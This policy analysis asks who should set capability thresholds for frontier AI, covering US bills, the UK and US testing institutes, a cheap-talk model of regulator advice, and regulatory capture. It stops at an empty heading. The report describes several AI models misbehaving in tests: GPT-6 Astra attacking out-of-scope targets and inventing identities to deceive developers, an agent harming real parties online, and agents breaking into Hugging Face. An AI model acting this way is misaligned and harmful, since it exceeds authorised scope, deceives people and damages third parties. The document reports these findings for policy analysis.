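Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so such an order isn't in itself a ruling that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Unless the government publishes its criterion, outsiders can't tell whether officials objected to what the models could do, how Anthropic had secured them, or something else, and other developers can't tell which of their own models might prompt the same response.

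On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and each signatory still writes its own thresholds.

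### Who would draw the line, and who could halt a model?

Several of the proposals in Washington would let developers write their own thresholds and let the government intervene in an emergency. One is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Each of the largest developers would have to hire an outside assessor licensed by a new under secretary of commerce. The assessor would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). If "acceptable" is not defined further, a private firm paid by the developer will decide what it means.

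The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Anthropic's draft bill, which it shared privately with members of Congress, would give the government less power to stop a model. The law firm Baker Botts describes the bill in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it. The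 judge would decide independently, but would rule on predicted harm rather than on the model's capabilities.

The draft is also narrower than the policy framework Anthropic published in June. The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight* reports that the framework named automated research that could speed up or amplify dangers as a further category of catastrophic risk. The draft does not make automated research alone a ground for blocking a model.

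A power to intervene only when danger is imminent is a poor substitute for a capability threshold. A model may be able to break into well-defended systems long before anyone is about to use it that way, and by the time the danger is imminent, a thief may have copied the model. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, makes a similar complaint. Three of the bill's four triggers for reporting a safety incident require no actual harm, so officials would receive many reports but could act only on large events.

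Dario Amodei has since gone beyond his company's draft. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that on 30 November he outlined legislation that would let the government block models it deemed unsafe after independent testing, and would require developers to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. Whoever wrote those thresholds would have much more power than the Commerce Department has under the October draft.

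The American AI Security Act, introduced by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler on 10 November, would require government review before every release it covers. The Commerce Department would write the rules, and developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before its first release and after substantial changes. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, MeriTalk reports.

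The NSA would have 30 days for each review and could take 30 more. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This prevents the agency from blocking a model by doing nothing, but a dangerous model could reach the market unexamined if there were too few reviewers. And because the review comes before release, it could miss harm from models that a company uses only internally, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face.

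Two other proposals are less complete. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It would require safety frameworks and allow the government to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). (Senator Mark Warner uses the same name for a different proposal, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, would lead the testing of models.)

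Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles in October. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents them as a guide for both legislation and executive action. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes federal testing as a central element. Her framework would also require developers to promptly report dangerous cyber capabilities and unsafe self-improvement. Requiring reports of dangerous capabilities depends on a definition of "dangerous", so a bill based on her principles would have to specify who sets that definition.

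*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned document from November, gives the clearest answer. It proposes that NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. Within six months, they would publish levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside AI companies to test whether the safeguards match the risk. The document doesn't say who could halt a model that fails, and without a named author it's hard to know who would take it up in Congress.

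None of these proposals was law at the start of December 2026.

| Proposal | Who draws the line | Who could halt a model | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers; the bill adds a harm figure for halts | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Private draft; Amodei proposed stronger rules on 30 November |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers, checked by licensed assessors | Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
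| House SAFE AI Act | Not settled until there is a bill | The federal government, in an emergency | Outline; sponsors are drafting the text |
| American AI Security Act | Commerce, by regulation; the NSA, model by model | The government, by withholding approval before release | Before two House committees |
| Cantwell's principles | Not settled until there is a bill | Not settled until there is a bill | Still a framework in mid-November |
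| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal agencies, in published levels | Not stated | Unsigned outline |

### Could Congress write the threshold itself?

More than fifteen organisations, from Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September to demand that any law "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards, and that independent audits become mandatory. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). The signatories argue that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause supports their argument.

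Congress also has a new mandate. Democrats won both chambers in November, and in one exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But legislators can't infer from a vote against a data centre how much help with virology an AI model should be allowed to give. The letter doesn't specify which part of the government should set the standards, and Congress, an agency and the White House would set them very differently.

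Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to write a capability limit into law. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is in place. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation and keep operating when someone tries to shut the system down.

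Existing models may already meet some of these criteria. Anterola and colleagues estimate that Mythos Preview has sped up AI research. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems without permission. Whether the ban would cover today's models therefore depends on how many criteria a model must meet and how strongly. A permanent ban needs a definition that will still make sense in ten years, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that it would be difficult to write one regulators could enforce. Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January.

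A bill can fail to cover the kind of incident it is meant to address. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing and involves a system that the company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill as written would apparently not have covered it.

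A company can correct a mistake like that in weeks, but Congress is much slower. Obernolte and Trahan had to split their June draft into 11 bills because it fell under as many as eight House committees. None of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said. If Congress had put a cyber threshold into a statute in 2024, it would probably still be debating how to amend it.

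### Agencies and the White House

Congress could avoid much of this delay by deciding how much risk is acceptable and telling an agency to write the capability thresholds. The agency's authority would then trace back to voters, and it could update the thresholds without a new law. ARI's other proposal, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, would add a clearly defined procedure for restricting or pausing models that break the rules or put the public at substantial risk.

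Federal agencies know a lot about the weapons that AI might help someone build. Gottheimer argues that outside testers can't replace government reviewers because they lack the necessary security clearances. This gives the government an advantage on biological and nuclear threats, but it has less of an advantage in understanding the models themselves. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* holds that the private sector has studied AI safety much more and knows much more about it.

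The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed federal framework on the grounds that deadlines won't produce methods that don't exist. The framework's severe-risk evaluations and outside audits depend on methods and certified assessors that nobody has yet developed. The same objection could be made to the six-month deadline for hazard levels in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*.

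The document compares its levels to the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The comparison illustrates well that more dangerous things need stronger safeguards. But a pathogen's main properties are fairly stable, whereas a developer can make a model much more capable by giving it new tools. An agency could publish levels in six months if it labelled them as provisional and had to revisit them when the evidence changed.

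The White House can act faster than Congress or an agency that has to write formal rules, which would be valuable if a model suddenly turned out to be dangerous. But leaving thresholds to the White House makes them depend heavily on who is president. In September, Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). With no published rule to follow, a president who holds that view may leave a dangerous model alone, and one with a grudge against a company could use a vague power to punish it.

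De Mooy proposes that officials publish the abilities that trigger a review, without having to reveal how they test models. Export rules have long stated public limits, such as encryption key length or processor speed, while the government kept its own assessment methods secret. Semafor replies that the current framework has few standards to hide, because its real use is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities. That may be a good reason for officials to see a model early, but it gives them no basis for blocking its release.

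### One threshold for the country, or several?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects instead to a patchwork of state rules. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) calls such a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". It accepts that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state law.

State laws don't yet set rival capability thresholds, so for now the patchwork is mostly differences in reporting, auditing and similar duties. Londono's argument would be much stronger if states set their own thresholds. A developer usually releases the same model across the country, so one state's strict biological threshold could hold back that model everywhere, even though voters in the other 49 states had no say in it.

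The coalition that wrote to the Senate wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. It worries that Congress might replace strong state laws with weaker national ones. This concern is reasonable while Congress has no agreed threshold, because giving up a state law would mean losing an existing protection in return for the promise of a better one. A compromise might let states require more disclosure and testing but allow only the federal government to block a model, at least after a national threshold exists.

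The two sponsors of the FRONTIER Act now appear to disagree about how far it should override state law. The bill they introduced would have stopped states from placing new duties on developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a new version that would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico reporting that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Trahan may go ahead without him.

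Republican support will still matter in the new Congress because Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, short of the two-thirds they would need in each chamber to override a veto from Trump. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, says in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* that he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk.

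## Should government testing institutes advise or decide?

Some of the bills in Congress would let a federal agency block a model, but the government institutes that now test frontier models have no such power. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI). The United States has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If either institute finds that a model is dangerous, the developer can still release it.

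### Four roles for a testing institute

An institute could publish its test results and leave others to act on them. It could also recommend where to set a threshold, for example by telling ministers that a model able to take over a well-defended company network needs stronger safeguards. In both roles it is an adviser, because developers are free to ignore it.

A law could instead make an institute's finding trigger a duty. For example, if a model completed a particular simulated attack in half of its runs, the developer could be required to delay the release until a regulator had reviewed the safeguards. The institute would only report the test result, but its report would have legal consequences. An arbiter has more power because it rules on whether the model has crossed the threshold, and the developer must obey the ruling.

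| Role | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Publish test results | Yes, sometimes weeks after a release | Stopped in June 2026 |
| Advise on thresholds | Advises ministers on risk; due to publish proposed international standards | Advises officials in private; works with industry on voluntary standards |
| Trigger a duty | No | No |
| Rule on a crossing | No | No |

### AISI's powers, money and access

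AISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no Act of Parliament establishes it, so ministers can change its work without a vote. They did so in February 2025, when the department's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced its new name, the AI Security Institute, and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. The announcement describes AISI's job as building evidence to help policymakers.

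AISI's budget is about eight times the $10 million a year that its American counterpart receives, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the ratio at almost six to one, perhaps because it also counts a federal loan to the American centre. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

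Developers show AISI their models before release under voluntary agreements, and its funding gives it no right to see them. In September 2026 AISI disclosed that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. By 12 October AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but it evidently needs the American government's consent as well as the developer's. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

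### From AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra to its release

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. In a simulated security exercise, the model carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's systems rely on, against targets outside the exercise's scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

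AISI ran these tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, and signs that it was in a simulation may have changed Astra's behavior. AISI concluded only that it was "possible" Astra would try the same thing outside a simulation.

OpenAI's system card, the safety report released with the model, described independent tests with these results. OpenAI's launch announcement left them out, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post from the software-security company Socket. The announcement instead gave OpenAI's own figures, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Astra looked better behaved than Sol in OpenAI's test and worse in AISI's.

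OpenAI began its restricted release on 3 September, and AISI published its results on 28 September. No public evidence shows that AISI's finding delayed the release or changed its terms. OpenAI may have had a good answer, since its standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks, but it didn't have to give AISI one. OpenAI's own capability thresholds didn't require a response either, because they cover what a model can do, and AISI had measured what Astra did without being asked to.

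When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over a similar fault, it acted on its own tests. AISI's work may have made the company look harder for the problem, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell.

Developers do respond to narrower findings. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that the American centre found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker could have combined them with another technique to take control of the computer systems the agent could reach, and the centre's demonstration worked about half the time. OpenAI credits such collaborations with making its products more secure. It has a strong reason to fix flaws that would harm its customers, and fixing them usually costs much less than delaying a release. Developers are more likely to ignore advice that is expensive to follow.

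### The Zero Energy test, if AISI had been an arbiter

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted attack route, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. GPT-6.2 Astra defeated it in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

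OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. AISI published its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 1 December, two weeks after the model went on sale. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards. The most visible response came from the National Cyber Security Centre, which told British organisations to take old systems offline and treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. AISI's finding therefore changed the official advice to potential victims, but the model stayed on sale.

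If success on Zero Energy had legally required OpenAI to stop, the company could not easily have argued that the result was luck. All 12 runs succeeded, and for that result the type of confidence interval that Anterola and colleagues use puts the true success rate above about 73%.

OpenAI would have had a better argument about the test's setup. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though still no login details. OpenAI could have said that the test showed what its models can do once inside a network, but not whether they can break in. As an adviser, AISI could disclose the mistake and promise to correct it in the next version. An arbiter would have to hear OpenAI's objection, decide whether the result still counted, and perhaps rerun the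 test while the release was on hold.

AISI's tests can also go wrong in ways that affect outsiders. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in a July 2026 evaluation, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. AISI published an account of what happened. OpenAI and Anthropic have had similar failures, so the incident hardly shows that AISI is less competent than they are. But a body that could punish developers for poor containment would need someone to supervise its own containment.

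### What has happened to the American centre

CAISSI is a small unit in the Commerce Department that, like AISI, tests models under voluntary agreements. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026) describes it as having $10 million a year, no permanent head, no published research and an informal line to the White House. Each of these would make it harder for CAISSI to rule on whether a model is dangerous.

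The centre's budget has been flat for three fiscal years, although Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026 if the loan is included. An arbiter would need enough staff to test every relevant model, repeat disputed tests and defend its rulings in court against very rich companies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told Congress that such experts could easily earn more elsewhere, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill to write the centre into law would give it $20 million a year, but the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

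In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he used to work. His successor, Chris Fall, left within months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now acting director. If a director can lose the job that quickly, staff have good reason to fear announcing that a model the president favours is too dangerous. If a former Anthropic employee ruled against one of the company's rivals, the ruling might also look like revenge. That is a reason for strict conflict-of-interest rules rather than dismissal at will.

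In June, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. A testing institute could still usefully advise the government in private. But if it decided whether models pass and kept its findings secret, outsiders couldn't check whether its rulings followed from the evidence, and other developers couldn't learn what would make their own models fail.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed an earlier report that three senior staff would move there and answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director. A political office could then soften a finding before anyone else saw it, and if the arrangement is informal, there might be no record of the change.

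The arrangement also has defenders, who think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre does need more influence. It seems to have tested the Anthropic model that the government took offline in the summer, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, but Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little effect on the decision.

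AISI is close to a political leader too, since its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the British prime minister on AI. The main difference is that AISI still publishes its findings, so the public can compare them with what ministers do. But publication depends on ministers' goodwill. AISI's letter of 29 November warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and AISI published the letter because the prime minister asked it to.

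### The case for each role

One argument for limiting institutes to advice is that developers may give them more access. A developer that trusts an institute may show it an unfinished model, discuss a strange result or admit that a safeguard is weak. If the same institute could block the release, the developer's lawyers would probably want to approve every answer. Larger companies were hesitant to share information with the EU's AI Office even before it could penalise them. An adviser can also publish a provisional finding without proving it to the standard a court would require.

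Advice is also easier to keep separate from value judgments. AISI's staff can estimate how often Astra attacks the wrong target without deciding how many such attacks the public should accept.

The case for letting institutes decide is that a developer with a dangerous model and a launch date has strong reasons to ignore advice, or to stop asking for it. Candid access is also less valuable if the developer can withdraw it, as AISI found in September. A legal right to test models would protect the institute from losing access, and binding rulings would reduce the disadvantage that careful developers face against careless ones.

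Advising and deciding can be assigned to separate bodies. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including the lack of a legal right to access models and the lack of a power to stop them. The committee wants ministers to decide how much risk is acceptable, AISI to supply the evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce the rules, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator could pause risky training or prohibit a release.

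This gives the value judgment to people whom voters can remove and leaves AISI to do what it does best. It wouldn't fully protect developers' candour with AISI, because they would have a reason to treat its staff as the regulator's investigators if its results could lead the regulator to block a model. The law can't easily make an engineer volunteer a worrying result, even though it can make a company hand over a model.

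A good compromise seems to be for AISI to announce in advance which test results would trigger a review. The regulator would then hear the developer's objections and decide what to do. That way, an error like the one in Zero Energy could lead to a short delay and another test rather than a lasting ban. Choosing the triggers would still be a value judgment, so ministers or Parliament should approve them.

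The British government hasn't gone that far. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, endorsed independent checks on developers, but it asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing. In October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, had objected that an earlier package contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

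### Protecting an institute from ministers and developers

An institute with legal power would need more protection than either one has now. Transformer argues that writing the American centre into law would help insulate it from politics and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. But a statute that only listed the centre's tasks wouldn't have stopped Burns from losing the job.

A fixed term for the director could help if the law also limited the grounds for dismissal. Congress has limited power to restrict a president's dismissals, so this would be easier to arrange in Britain.

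A duty to publish is probably the most useful protection for an institute that remains an adviser. If AISI had been required to publish its main results on the day of a release, readers could have immediately compared its 29.2% for Astra with OpenAI's 0%. The institute would need to be able to withhold dangerous details, but the developer shouldn't control what the institute leaves out. Liam Byrne, who chairs the MPs' committee, told the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's report, according to the transcript he published, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

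### The international network

A British arbiter could keep a model off the British market but would struggle to stop a company in San Francisco from training it or using it internally. A threshold that several countries enforced would be harder to escape. Government institutes have had an international network since 2024, and its members have run joint tests to make their methods and results more comparable. These tests help countries agree on how to measure a model, which they can do without agreeing on how much danger to accept.

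The network doesn't appear to have agreed on a capability threshold. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 group of large economies meets in Miami, but the Prime Minister's Office presents them as material for discussion.

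## Can regulators stay independent when developers hold the knowledge?

Regulators can stay independent of AI developers only if they can check enough of what developers tell them. Whoever sets a capability threshold needs to know what models can do, and developers have most of that knowledge. This information asymmetry gives developers influence over a regulator's decisions even if nobody lies or takes a bribe.

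### How industries capture regulators

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit. This became known as capture, although his article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. A few producers with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of consumers who each have little at stake. ProMarket (2021) explains that producers can then lobby, fund political campaigns and offer politicians jobs after they leave office.

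Frontier AI fits this pattern, since a handful of companies gain from a lenient threshold and almost everyone shares the risk. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that the technology changes quickly and that lawmakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts with a stake in the outcome. Officials may also come to share developers' assumptions about which dangers are realistic, or hope to work for a developer later. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 paper on capture in the United States. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, and nine named information management.

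Those interviews suggest where to look for capture, but they don't show that it has happened. Another ProMarket essay criticises Stigler's phrase "as a rule" as an overclaim. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). To show capture, a critic needs evidence that policy moved away from the public interest towards the industry's, and that the industry deliberately caused the shift. They also distinguish weak capture, which makes regulation less useful, from strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than with no regulation.

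Groups other than developers could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, and that lawyers, media companies and other professions could press a central regulator to protect them from AI. Those groups probably care more about their incomes than about biological weapons, but they would still have reason to lobby a regulator that could block models.

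### How much can a regulator learn from an interested expert?

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models advice from an expert who has a stake in the decision. The decision-maker can't verify the expert's reports, and making a report has no direct effect on the expert's payoff.

Suppose a model's danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows the number. The regulator chooses how strict the safeguards will be, also from 0 to 1, and wants strictness to equal danger. The developer wants strictness to be 0.1 lower than danger. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen strictness and the one it wanted.

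The developer can't credibly report its model's exact danger level. If the regulator believed such reports, a developer whose model had a danger level of 0.6 would report 0.5 and get the strictness it wanted. A regulator that expected this would add 0.1 to every report, and the developer would respond by reporting an even lower number.

A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the developer reports only whether danger is above or below a cut-off *c*. The regulator's best response is to set strictness at the middle of the range, which is *c*/2 after a low report and (1 + *c*)/2 after a high one. The developer will report honestly on both sides of the cut-off only if it is indifferent between the two responses when danger is exactly *c*. At that point it wants a strictness of *c* − 0.1, which must therefore lie halfway between them:

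*c* − 0.1 = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2]

This gives a cut-off of 0.7, so the regulator sets strictness at 0.35 or 0.85. A developer whose model has a danger of 0.68 wants a strictness of 0.58, which is closer to 0.35, so it truthfully reports that the danger is below the cut-off. At a danger of 0.72 it wants 0.62, which is closer to 0.85, so it truthfully reports that the danger is above the cut-off. With a gap of 0.1, no report with three or more categories would be credible. The regulator therefore can't distinguish a model with a danger of 0.05 from one with a danger of 0.65, and treats both as mild.

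For a gap of *b*, the cut-off is ½ + 2*b*, a formula that Dean (2017) derives for an equivalent case in *Cheap Talk*. At a gap of 0.25, the cut-off reaches 1, which leaves no range above it. At that gap or any larger one, no report is credible, so the regulator gains nothing by asking.

The regulator's average loss depends on how it decides:

| How the regulator decides, with a gap of 0.1 | Average loss |
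|---|---|
| Sets strictness at 0.5 without asking anyone | 0.083 |
| Acts on the developer's report | 0.031 |
| Lets the developer choose the strictness | 0.010 |
| Relies on its own unbiased test, with a typical error of 0.05 | 0.0025 |

When the developer prefers a threshold 0.1 more lenient than the regulator does, the regulator does better in the model by letting the developer choose than by asking for its advice. A threshold that is consistently 0.1 too lenient does less harm than one based on a report with only two categories. This is a serious argument for letting developers set their own thresholds if their interests are close to the public's, but it fails when the gap exceeds about 0.29, where the regulator would do better to ignore the developer altogether. The model also assumes that a threshold that is too lenient is no worse than one that is equally too strict, which is doubtful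 if failing to catch a dangerous capability could kill thousands of people.

The regulator's own test can be more useful than the developer's advice, even if it reveals less than the developer knows. In this example, that is true of any unbiased test with a typical error below about 0.17.

The original model leaves out independent tests, penalties for false reports and repeated dealings, in which a developer that lied could lose the regulator's trust. All three can make honest reports more likely. But in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) found that a decision-maker's own information may make the expert's reports less informative. A regulator that builds a laboratory to run its own tests might therefore get less informative reports from developers. The original model also assumes that the developer knows exactly how dangerous its AI system is, which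 real developers don't.

### Lobbying over the EU Code of Practice

The drafting of the EU's Code of Practice provides the clearest evidence of industry pressure on AI rules. The 13 experts who led the drafting took comments from about 1,000 participants. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that in early 2025 Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobby paper. The US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code.

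Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, used interviews and lobby papers to investigate the drafting of the EU AI Code of Practice. They concluded that technology companies had "structural advantages" and had weakened the rules, Euronews (2025) reported. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies that the campaigners say had privileged access. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) similarly complains that the Commission gave a few leading American companies special access in the final weeks.

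Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two groups also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, alleging that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. A conflict of interest is a reason to examine the consultancies' work more closely, but it doesn't show that they changed the text.

The lobbying is well documented, but its effect is mostly inferred. The drafters may have made some assessments of risks to fundamental rights voluntary because they yielded to companies, or because they doubted that anyone could measure those risks well. CSET judged that the final safety chapter went far beyond industry practice, and Meta refused to sign the Code. This looks more like weak capture, at most, than an industry writing its own rules.

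According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU*, the same groups later made the broader allegation that the Commission adopted the industry's main lobbying messages in the Digital Omnibus, its plan to reopen the AI Act and other digital laws. The similarity could mean that companies persuaded the Commission or that it reached the same view independently.

### Staff who move between developers and public bodies

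People who work on frontier AI often move between companies and government. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, and Paul Christiano, the first head of AI safety at the American institute, both worked at OpenAI before joining government. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, later joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded AISI, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft after leaving office.

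These moves give officials who hope to work for a developer an incentive to soften decisions about it. The public can't easily tell which officials have that incentive, since they have no reason to disclose it. None of the moves shows that anyone softened a decision, however. Public bodies need staff who understand frontier models, and a person who left a developer over safety may be harder on it than an outsider would be.

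AISI's record is some evidence that depending on a developer doesn't always influence an institute's decisions. AISI relies on OpenAI's cooperation to test models before release, yet it published unwelcome findings about both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. These cases don't show whether AISI has held back other findings, but they count against the view that an institute without a legal right of access will only publish good news.

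### Auditors whom developers choose and pay

Private auditors could do some of the checking for regulators, but they often depend on developers too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January 2026 developers took part in outside assessments voluntarily, under negotiated confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely saw. Developers could influence the timing and scope of an assessment and what the assessors published. An assessor that wanted access to a developer's next model therefore had a reason to avoid upsetting that developer.

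Assessors also face financial pressure. Philanthropists and AI companies together fund most assessment organisations. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may start approving whatever they see. They say this happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. For AI, they describe softer findings as a possible effect of this pressure, not a proven one. They also report that British and American government tests have uncovered problems that developers fixed before release.

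The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four groups that OpenAI later chose as embedded assessors. These organisations have first-hand experience of the pressure, but they could also benefit if auditing grows as the paper recommends.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, the highest that current audits reach, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. They could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible. A regulator that relied on today's audits would therefore have to take much of a developer's evidence on trust.

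### The Boeing 737 MAX

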